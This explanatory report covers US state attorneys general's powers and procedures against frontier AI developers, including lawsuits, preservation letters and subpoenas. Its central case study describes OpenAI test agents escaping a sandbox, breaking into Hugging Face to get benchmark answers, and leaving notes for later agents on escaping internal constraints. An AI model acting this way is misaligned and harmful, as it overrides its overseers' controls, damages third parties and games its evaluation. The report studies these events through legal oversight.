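# State attorney general enforcement against frontier AI developers: powers, procedures and limits

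## State attorneys general, frontier developers and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who advises its government, represents it in court, and can investigate and sue companies on behalf of the state and its people. Since August 2025, attorneys general from both parties have used these powers on companies that build artificial intelligence, most often OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. They began with warning letters, and by the summer of 2026 they were issuing compulsory demands for documents and filing lawsuits.

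State attorneys general have relied mostly on old laws. Congress has passed no general statute on how companies may develop advanced AI, and 26 attorneys general were still urging it to create a framework in September 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). At first, the states complained mainly about chatbots' effects on users, especially children. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The attorneys general then had to consider whether laws written to address problems such as misleading advertising and river pollution could apply to a developer's internal experiments.

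### The office and its powers

All 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories have an attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. Maine's legislature chooses its attorney general by secret ballot, and Tennessee's supreme court appoints that state's.

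Most attorneys general are independent of the governor because they are elected. According to the government-relations firm MultiState, an elected attorney general answers to the voters and can pursue an independent agenda, while an appointed one answers to whoever made the appointment. A governor courting an AI company's investment usually cannot order an elected attorney general to drop a case against the company.

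State attorneys general get their powers from state constitutions, statutes and the common law. Forty-five state constitutions establish the office, and the other five states created it by statute, according to Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?* Statutes also assign the attorney general specific duties, such as enforcing consumer laws. The oldest source is the common law, meaning custom and past court decisions. Myers (2021), in *Common Law Powers*, traces the office's authority to represent the public back to this source, and argues that common law powers still matter most where attorneys general want to protect the public in "new and developing areas".

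Two common-law powers on NAAG's list have already mattered for AI, though their scope depends on each state's courts. An attorney general may ask a court to end a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, as California has done against OpenAI. An attorney general may also enforce charitable trusts, which gave the states a say over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. KQED reported that OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company in October 2025 was tied to an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

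The attorney general represents the state and its residents as a body. A family that blames a chatbot for a child's death can complain to the office, which may seek restitution for consumers but does not represent the family.

### Civil enforcement and criminal prosecution

In a civil case, the state sues like any other plaintiff. It generally has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, and if it wins, the court can order the company to pay money or change its conduct. In a criminal case, the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person or company committed a crime. A conviction can bring a fine or, for a person, prison.

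Attorneys general do far more civil enforcement than criminal prosecution. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) lists civil enforcement among their functions in every state and describes their criminal work as mainly appeals. Only the attorneys general of Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island can prosecute all state crimes. Elsewhere, local prosecutors handle most crimes, and the attorney general needs a statute or some other specific authority to prosecute.

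Civil enforcement usually starts with state consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has authorized its attorney general to enforce one, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026) explains, though coverage and remedies differ. The statutes are worded broadly enough to cover products that legislators did not foresee. Under the typical statute, according to Open Casebook, the attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer relied on the false statement. The office can obtain documents before it sues, without a judge's approval or the "probable cause" needed for a search warrant. If the case succeeds, the remedies can include an injunction (a court order to do or stop something), civil penalties and restitution.

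An attorney general who thinks a chatbot is dangerous can sue without a statute about chatbots. It may be enough that the company told the public the product was safe. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took this route against OpenAI in June 2026. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state against the company. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Zweifel-Keegan observes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that all eight suits rest on the same kind of law and the same core allegation, that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it had reason to know better. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had put in place parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states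 sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Consumer law applies less clearly to harm that happens during testing, before the company sells anything, as with the model that attacked Hugging Face. In such cases, a state has to base its consumer law claim on something the company told the public about its testing, or find a second legal theory, and California has tried both.

### Which companies are frontier developers

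A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. State laws define the term using numerical thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies it to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The company is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

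A private lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 lists the main American frontier developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as the "Frontier AI Companies". One of the lawyers on it, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Anthropic (San Francisco), Google (Mountain View) and Meta (Menlo Park) are also based in California and incorporated in Delaware. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, is based and incorporated in Texas.

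This geography gives California and Delaware legal power that other states lack over most of the industry. Iowa, for instance, must show that its courts have jurisdiction over a company whose offices and computers are elsewhere.

Many of the states' AI actions also cover companies that are not frontier developers. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies to demand better safeguards for chatbots, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but also makers of companion chatbots such as Replika and Character Technologies.

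### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its own models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that the company says it never meant to release. According to its statement of 21 July 2026, OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to see the most they could do. For safety it relied on a "sandbox", a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

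The models were running as agents, meaning they could take long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. Some of them exploited an unknown flaw to get out of the sandbox and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark and said their actions were unintended.

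California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of individual agents. That is compatible with OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to between 11 and 13 July, although agents had got out onto the internet on 8 July and others had done so in May. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but reported no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, and said that its own customers' data was not affected.

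Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI discovered the activity itself and told Hugging Face, or learned of it from Hugging Face. This matters legally because the states accuse OpenAI of failing to watch its own experiments. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Its technical report dates that detection to 19 July and says that OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in and informed Hugging Face on 20 July. Bonta, however, says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. On either account, about a week passed between the end of the intrusion and the day OpenAI recognized it as the work of its own agents.

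OpenAI's report describes earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test that they allowed to continue. On 5 July responders shut down an internal service after finding that agents had taken it over. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court would have to test that allegation, but OpenAI's own chronology is useful evidence for it.

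OpenAI described the episode as an unprecedented cyber incident. It deactivated the prototype and tightened controls on its research systems, accepting some loss of speed. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI-safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

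In his complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

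### The August 2026 letter

The states' first joint response came less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Fifteen attorneys general signed the Iowa Attorney General's letter of 3 August 2026 to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Six are from the South (Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas), five from the Midwest (Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska), three from the West (Idaho, Montana and Utah) and one from Pennsylvania. All 15 are Republicans. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not sign.

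The signatories wrote that, on the facts already public, OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, mentioning data privacy and consumer protection laws. They cited no particular statute and did not explain how either kind of law would apply to an internal test. They drew their facts from press reports, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's own statements, and had no internal company documents at that stage.

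They demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant evidence, which the letter sorts into 11 categories, and ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activity. They also demanded that it "cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking, until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way.

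Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, was blunter in public, accusing OpenAI of having "downplayed the severity of this breach" (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it was investigating with Hugging Face and would add stronger safeguards to future training and tests (quoted in City & State PA, *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack*).

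On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026), one of the signatories, announced a subpoena to OpenAI about the incident, which turned a request into a formal demand.

### State actions since August 2025

OpenAI had already received a state subpoena before Alabama's. New York served one on 12 June, before the Hugging Face incident, as part of a multistate investigation, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general. The inquiry covered advertising, health data, minors and the chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, among other things, and OpenAI said it was cooperating.

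The table lists the main steps up to early December 2026. The latest entry concerns Character.AI, a chatbot company that is not a frontier developer. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the company planned to auction its platform and the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts.

| Date | States | Action | Source |
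|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | Warn leading AI companies about chatbots that harm children | Joint letter |
| September 2025 | California, Delaware | Write to OpenAI about children's safety | The Center Square |
| October 2025 | California | Reaches an agreement with OpenAI on its restructuring | KQED |
| 10 December 2025 | 42 attorneys general | Demand chatbot safeguards from 13 companies | Pennsylvania Attorney General |
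| June 2026 | Florida | Sues OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT | Florida Attorney General |
| 12 June 2026 | New York, for a coalition | Serves a subpoena on OpenAI | HNGN |
| 3 August 2026 | 15 attorneys general | Write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident | Iowa Attorney General |
| 24 August 2026 | Alabama | Announces a subpoena to OpenAI about the incident | Alabama Attorney General |
| 24 September 2026 | 26 attorneys general | Urge Congress to regulate AI development | Minnesota Attorney General |
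| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | File separate suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT | Xinhua |
| 16 November 2026 | California | Sues OpenAI over unsafe testing | California Attorney General |
| 24 November 2026 | 42 attorneys general | Oppose Character.AI's sale of user chats | California Attorney General |

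## Evidence preservation demands

An attorney general who suspects a company of breaking the law can send it a preservation demand, a letter telling it to keep evidence that may matter in an investigation or lawsuit. This is the quickest way to protect evidence while the state decides whether to sue. The attorney general doesn't need a judge's approval and doesn't have to settle first which law the company may have broken. On 3 August 2026, fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a preservation demand about the Hugging Face incident.

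A preservation demand is a request, not a court order. In the letter led by the Iowa Attorney General, the signatories "ask" OpenAI to keep the material and warn that failing to do so "could result in spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue". Spoliation means losing or destroying evidence that one had a legal duty to keep. No court would fine OpenAI merely for ignoring the letter, but the law already requires the company to keep evidence for foreseeable lawsuits, and a judge in a later case can penalize it for failing to. Destroying evidence on purpose can also be a crime.

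### When the duty begins

A company must start keeping evidence once it faces a lawsuit or should reasonably expect one. The American Association for Justice, an organization of trial lawyers, defines spoliation in terms of "pending or reasonably foreseeable litigation". Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs lost electronic data in federal court, has a similar test, and neither requires anyone to have sent a preservation letter.

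OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face break-in therefore probably began before 3 August, because the company knew by 20 July that its agents had broken into another company's servers. If a system deletes its logs after 30 days, it would delete a log of the 27 June monitoring alert on 27 July, after OpenAI knew of the break-in but a week before the attorneys general wrote.

The letter adds proof of notice. OpenAI might have argued that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit about tests unrelated to Hugging Face, but that argument is much weaker after 3 August. The letter also gives the company's lawyers a list of what to preserve, which a judge can compare with what the company kept.

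However, an attorney general cannot enlarge the duty to preserve evidence just by listing more material in a demand. In a filing in the New York Times copyright case, OpenAI (2025) cited a California federal decision, *Al Otro Lado v. Nielsen*, for the principle that a company need only keep what the other side could obtain in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. That excludes material that is irrelevant or would cost far more to keep than it could be worth to the case.

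A preservation letter can also help the company that receives it. The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and wrote on 23 January 2024 to remind it to keep ChatGPT's output, according to a motion for sanctions by the Times and other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI replied in February that it would be "not feasible" to keep all ChatGPT conversations indefinitely. By OpenAI's account, the Times did not object for ten months, and OpenAI later used that silence against the Times in court. An attorney general who receives a similar reply should respond to it.

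### What the company must do

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an influential 2003 decision, a New York federal judge held that a company expecting litigation must suspend its routine destruction of documents and put a "litigation hold" in place. The company's lawyers work out which employees and systems have relevant material, tell those employees in writing not to delete anything, and have engineers switch off automatic deletion. They then need to check that the hold worked, because a server may keep erasing logs on schedule even if every employee complies.

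The harder part of preserving evidence at an AI company is stopping automatic deletion. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, lawyers at Duane Morris, warn in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that traditional legal holds miss short-lived and machine-generated data. They advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for a single product, region or group of users. Without such controls, a company may have to either keep everything or lose evidence.

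### Sanctions for lost evidence

In federal court, a judge applying Rule 37(e) must find that the company should have kept the data, that it lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and that the other side cannot get the same information elsewhere. Hugging Face's logs, for instance, might replace some of OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, but they could not replace records of what the agents did beforehand inside OpenAI's sandbox.

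If the loss has damaged the other side's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", a phrase that Taft's *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)* singles out in its account of the drafting. The judge might let the state tell the jury about the missing records, or bar the company from relying on those that survived.

Under Rule 37(e), a judge may impose the harshest measures only if the company acted with "specific intent" to deprive the other side of the data (Allman, 2024). The judge may then tell the jury to assume that the lost data were unfavorable to the company, which lawyers call an adverse inference, or enter judgment against the company. Several federal appeals courts used to allow an adverse inference for mere negligence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, notes that the rule ended this for electronic data but did not change the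 law on physical evidence. Almost everything an AI lab might lose is electronic, so a lab that carelessly lets its logs expire is much safer in federal court than one that deletes them to hide something.

Rule 37(b) lets a federal judge punish a company for disobeying a discovery order, and its text does not require intent to deprive anyone of evidence. The signatories of the August 2026 letter cannot use that rule based on the letter alone, because no judge issued an order.

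Attorneys general often sue in state courts, which apply their own rules. *The Roberts Court and Lost ESI* (Parness, 2022) discusses state spoliation law as another way to deter and remedy the loss of electronic data. Some states are stricter than the federal courts. In *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015), New York's highest court accepted that a judge may give an adverse-inference instruction when a company has negligently destroyed data, if the other side shows that the data were relevant. A few states also let victims of spoliation bring a separate suit over it. Rule 37(e) leaves such claims intact, according to the official committee note, which the e-Discovery Team reproduces.

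States also make it a crime to destroy evidence in order to keep it from an investigation or a court. Individual employees can be charged as well as the company. An engineer who wiped a server after learning of the letter would struggle to claim that they didn't know about the investigation.

### The 11 categories in the August 2026 letter

The 11 categories of material that OpenAI should keep fall into four subjects.

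| Subject | Categories | Material to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The July intrusion | 4 | Records of the break-in, including other accounts and services the agents used; how OpenAI discovered it; the pre-release model; internal reviews and public statements |
| Other incidents | 3 | Cases in which models used login details they had found exposed online; earlier unauthorized intrusions into any computer system; notes that agents left for later versions of themselves, and OpenAI's response |
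| Testing in general | 2 | Current and past tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking; policies and oversight for the safety of any test of any OpenAI model |
| Staff | 2 | Concerns, complaints and recommendations about safeguards for testing; materials on everyone involved in any of the other subjects or with knowledge of them |

Only the first four categories are about July 2026. The others have no starting date, and one covers safety procedures for every evaluation OpenAI has ever run. Each category begins with "all materials relating in any way to", so a 2024 chat message in which an engineer complained about a test could fall within the list.

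The attorneys general reached back so far because a state trying to show that OpenAI was careless, or that it misled the public about its safety practices, would want to prove what the company knew before the break-in. For example, the signatories wrote, citing Reuters, that an agent had left notes telling later agents how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. If OpenAI's staff found those notes before July, the company would struggle to present the escape as a surprise. The signatories also asked for recommendations for more human monitoring that managers had turned down, which would be just as damaging.

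OpenAI called the incident "an important moment for AI safety" and said it took the officials' questions seriously, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. It also promised them a technical report. That report would be the company's own account of events, so the states would need the underlying records to check it.

### What counts as evidence at an AI lab

A state investigating an AI test that went wrong needs technical records as well as the emails and documents that make up most of the evidence in an ordinary business dispute. Engineers would normally discard some of the technical records. Staff messages may be the best record of why OpenAI let its hacking tests continue after the alert on 27 June.

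The most important evidence to preserve is the model itself. Labs save a model as a checkpoint, a file of the numerical settings it had at a given point in training. If OpenAI deleted the deactivated prototype's checkpoint, no outside expert could test how readily the model tries to break out of a sandbox. The letter's category on the pre-release model is broad enough to cover the checkpoint.

Investigators need the agents' transcripts, which record step by step the commands the agents issued, the results they got back and any reasoning they wrote down. A checkpoint cannot show what the model did on a particular day, because the same model may act differently each time it runs. Without transcripts, nobody could tell whether the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's complaint were trivial or serious.

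The timestamps on monitoring alerts show when OpenAI could have known of a problem, and would help settle whether the company discovered the July activity by itself. The state of the sandbox is the easiest evidence to lose, because engineers routinely delete these environments after a test, along with the network settings and software versions that would show how an agent got out. To preserve a sandbox, they have to copy it before they shut it down.

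The quantity of data is itself a problem. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers in this one incident. The signatories also quoted a report that OpenAI's tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

According to the News Plaintiffs in the copyright case, OpenAI keeps users' ChatGPT conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable. A judge might not treat compressed data as lost under Rule 37(e) because they still exist, but they are of little use to an investigator until someone pays to restore them.

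### The New York Times preservation order

In the same case, the court ordered OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted. Although this was private litigation, it shows what a judge can require beyond a preservation letter and how a company is likely to respond.

The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Both sides agreed that they would have to examine a sample, since no one could read tens of billions of conversations. They disagreed about conversations that users had deleted. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery in New York, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could instead set the deleted conversations apart or make them anonymous. By May OpenAI still had not committed to doing so without an order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that users were deleting a significant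 number of conversations.

The *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers under whose contracts OpenAI stored none of their data.

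OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds. It had promised users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, and people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and business plans on that understanding. It also argued that the order was disproportionate to the needs of the case. It said that full compliance would take months of engineering work, and that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims.

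The main dispute was whether the deleted conversations differed from the rest. In a second *Order* three days later, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider and described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users delete more often than others, a sample of the surviving conversations will understate the copying. OpenAI responded that the publishers had no evidence that anyone behaved this way. Its argument was especially strong for the API, whose customers cannot select individual logs to delete and so could not hide what they had done. Wang still kept the API within the order.

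She tried to reassure users at a hearing on 27 May, saying the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected it on 26 June. Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

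The order ended by agreement in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, released OpenAI from saving newly deleted conversations as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the duty began. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving conversations from accounts linked to web domains listed by the publishers. The agreement did not change the company's ordinary duties under Rule 37(e).

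The parties still dispute what OpenAI deleted. In their July 2026 motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the order and therefore had to replace more than a million of the 20 million in the agreed sample. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample, to find that the logs show substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. OpenAI had said in June 2025 that it had taken the steps immediately available to it and was saving ChatGPT and API text. In August 2026 it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). As of 2 November 2026, the copyright claims were awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

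### Privacy and proportionality in state investigations

The same privacy argument would be weak if OpenAI made it against the August 2026 letter. The letter is mostly about the company's tests of its own models, which had no users to whom OpenAI had promised anything. Some of the records may contain other people's data, such as the credentials the agents took from Hugging Face, but OpenAI could restrict access to those records without deleting them. In the suits that Florida and eight other states have brought over ChatGPT, however, much of the evidence of what the chatbot told children is in users' conversations, so the states will probably face the objections that the Times faced.

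Proportionality is OpenAI's better argument against the letter. Keeping every record of one break-in is plainly reasonable, but keeping every transcript and sandbox from every safety test might not be. A company in this position can offer to limit the hold by date or type of test, much as OpenAI and the publishers eventually narrowed theirs. If the two sides cannot agree, no judge can settle the dispute until either side goes to court.

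They also have no sure way of finding out that something is missing. A company that loses evidence after receiving a letter might not have to admit it until discovery in a lawsuit, which may never be filed. Alabama dealt with this by issuing a subpoena three weeks after the letter. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI not to destroy or lose relevant documents and to notify the office immediately if it does. For any requested document that no longer exists, OpenAI must say who was responsible for destroying it, and when, how and why it was destroyed.

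## Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

An attorney general can require a company to hand over documents, answer written questions and send employees to testify under oath before the state has decided whether to sue. Some states call this demand an investigative subpoena and others call it a civil investigative demand, but the two work in much the same way. The power is important in cases about AI testing because the company holds most of the evidence. Private plaintiffs have no equivalent power, so a family that blames ChatGPT for a death must first file a complaint and usually sees no internal documents until discovery begins.

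Under a subpoena, the company searches its own files, whereas a search warrant lets officers enter the building and search for themselves. If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general has to ask a judge to order it to. Lawyers call such a subpoena "non-self-executing", and much of the law in this area follows from the need for a court order.

### Four state statutes

Each state sets its own rules on who may issue a demand and on what grounds. In the table, the "return date" is the recipient's deadline to respond.

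| Statute | Who may issue the demand | Grounds | What the state may demand | How the recipient can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Government Code, section 11180 and following | The head of a state department, including the attorney general | A matter within the department's jurisdiction | Documents, testimony and written answers | By objecting when the attorney general asks a court to enforce it |
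| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, section 501.206 | The attorney general or a local state attorney | Reason to believe that someone has violated the act | Testimony, documents and other evidence | By petition before the return date or within five working days of service, whichever is later |
| Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, sections 17.60 and 17.61 | The attorney general's consumer protection division | For documents, a belief that the recipient may hold material relevant to a possible violation | Documents, sworn written statements and examination under oath | By petition before the return date or within 20 days of service, whichever is sooner |
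| New York Executive Law, section 63(12) | The attorney general | Suspected repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business | Testimony and documents | By asking the attorney general to withdraw or narrow it, then moving to quash it in court |

California's statute is the broadest of the four. When Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, he had to be investigating a matter within his department's jurisdiction, but he did not first have to accuse the company of breaking any law. New York's statute covers more than consumer protection, since "illegality" can mean persistent violation of almost any federal, state or local law.

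Florida's "reason to believe" standard leaves the attorney general a lot of room, though it sounds stricter. In a non-AI example from Orrick (2026), Florida's attorney general used the act to subpoena the Environmental Law Institute, a nonprofit, over whether its training program for judges promoted one side of climate litigation while claiming to be impartial.

### The legal test

Courts judge these demands by the lenient standard of *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order about their business practices, and the producers called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, holding that an inquiry is valid if it is within the agency's authority, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant".

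Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. But he said an investigation can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to its proper subject, that it exceeds the agency's power.

California's supreme court adopted the same test in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). New York's highest court set a slightly stricter one in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), requiring the attorney general to show authority, relevance and some factual basis for the investigation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI supplied the factual basis when it announced that its models had broken into another company.

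Judges usually won't decide at the subpoena stage whether consumer law covers internal tests, so OpenAI's most obvious objection, that the attorney general has no authority over them, would usually have to wait. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a shoe manufacturer resist a Labor Department subpoena by arguing that the statute did not cover the plants under investigation. The department was entitled to the records first because it needed them to work out whether the law applied. State courts are free to require more from an attorney general before enforcing a subpoena.

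A company has a better chance of narrowing a subpoena than of defeating it. A judge who thinks a request goes too far can limit it to certain years or tests and enforce the narrowed version.

### From service to contempt

The process begins when the attorney general serves the demand on the company. Alabama sent its subpoena by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco. (Whether a state can force an out-of-state company to comply is a separate question of jurisdiction.)

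The two sides' lawyers then negotiate, often for months. They agree on which employees' files the company will search, the search terms and date range, and which documents it will produce first. Most disputes end at this stage because the attorney general wants useful documents soon and the company would rather not have a judge read out its objections in public. An AI lab has a further reason to negotiate, because a request for "all documents" about a test, read literally, could cover millions of lines of agent transcripts that no state office could read.

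Disputes the lawyers can't settle become formal objections, most commonly that the demand is too broad. Another objection is privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice and material prepared for litigation, but not the underlying facts. OpenAI could withhold a lawyer's memo about the July break-in, but not the server logs just because it had sent the lawyer a copy.

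Reports by outside investigators may or may not be protected from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its data breach. The bank had hired the firm through its lawyers, but the court found that it would have needed a similar report for business reasons. An attorney general could make the same argument about unpublished findings by the outside groups that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face incident.

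Trade secrets get weaker protection. California's Evidence Code lets an owner withhold a trade secret unless doing so would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In practice, a company usually produces the material under an agreement that restricts who can see it. California makes it a misdemeanor for officials to disclose confidential business information obtained in such an investigation, with exceptions such as testimony in court. A lab might reasonably worry more about hackers than about officials disclosing its secrets. A copy of an unreleased model in a state office would be a target for theft, so the lab could offer to let the state's experts examine the model at the lab.

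The company then produces the documents in batches and may have to swear that the production is complete. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires the person who compiled OpenAI's response to sign an affidavit that the search was "diligent, complete, and comprehensive" and that OpenAI withheld nothing except privileged material. OpenAI must list each document it withholds or redacts, with its date, author, recipients and the privilege claimed, and must send anything relevant it finds later.

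If the company refuses or only partly complies, the attorney general petitions a state court to compel it. In California, the judge orders the company to explain why it hasn't complied and, if the attorney general issued the subpoena properly, orders it to comply. In a multistate investigation, one state can go to court for the group. In 2023, Tennessee's attorney general went to court in Nashville to get internal messages from TikTok as part of a multistate investigation.

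A company that disobeys the judge's order is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies. In the best-known recent example under New York's section 63(12), the state's attorney general subpoenaed Donald Trump's business records in December 2021. A judge ordered him to comply in February 2022, then held him in contempt in April and fined him $10,000 a day. He paid $110,000. A fine of that size would be trivial for a company as large as OpenAI, though a judge can set a larger one.

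Some statutes punish deliberate evasion even if no court has ordered compliance. Florida allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for hiding or destroying material to avoid a subpoena. Texas makes similar conduct a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail.

### The multistate subpoena of 12 June 2026

New York's attorney general sent the subpoena that OpenAI received on 12 June, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subjects, which includes user engagement and retention, the treatment of minors and seniors, "deep learning models" and company policies. The states were investigating ChatGPT as a consumer product.

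Press accounts conflict over which other states took part and which led the group. Stan reports 42 attorneys general, as does Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, wrote only of "several states"; he had asked a dozen attorneys general for details, and none had replied. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, relying on the New York Times, names New York and Colorado among the leaders, while ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* names New York and California.

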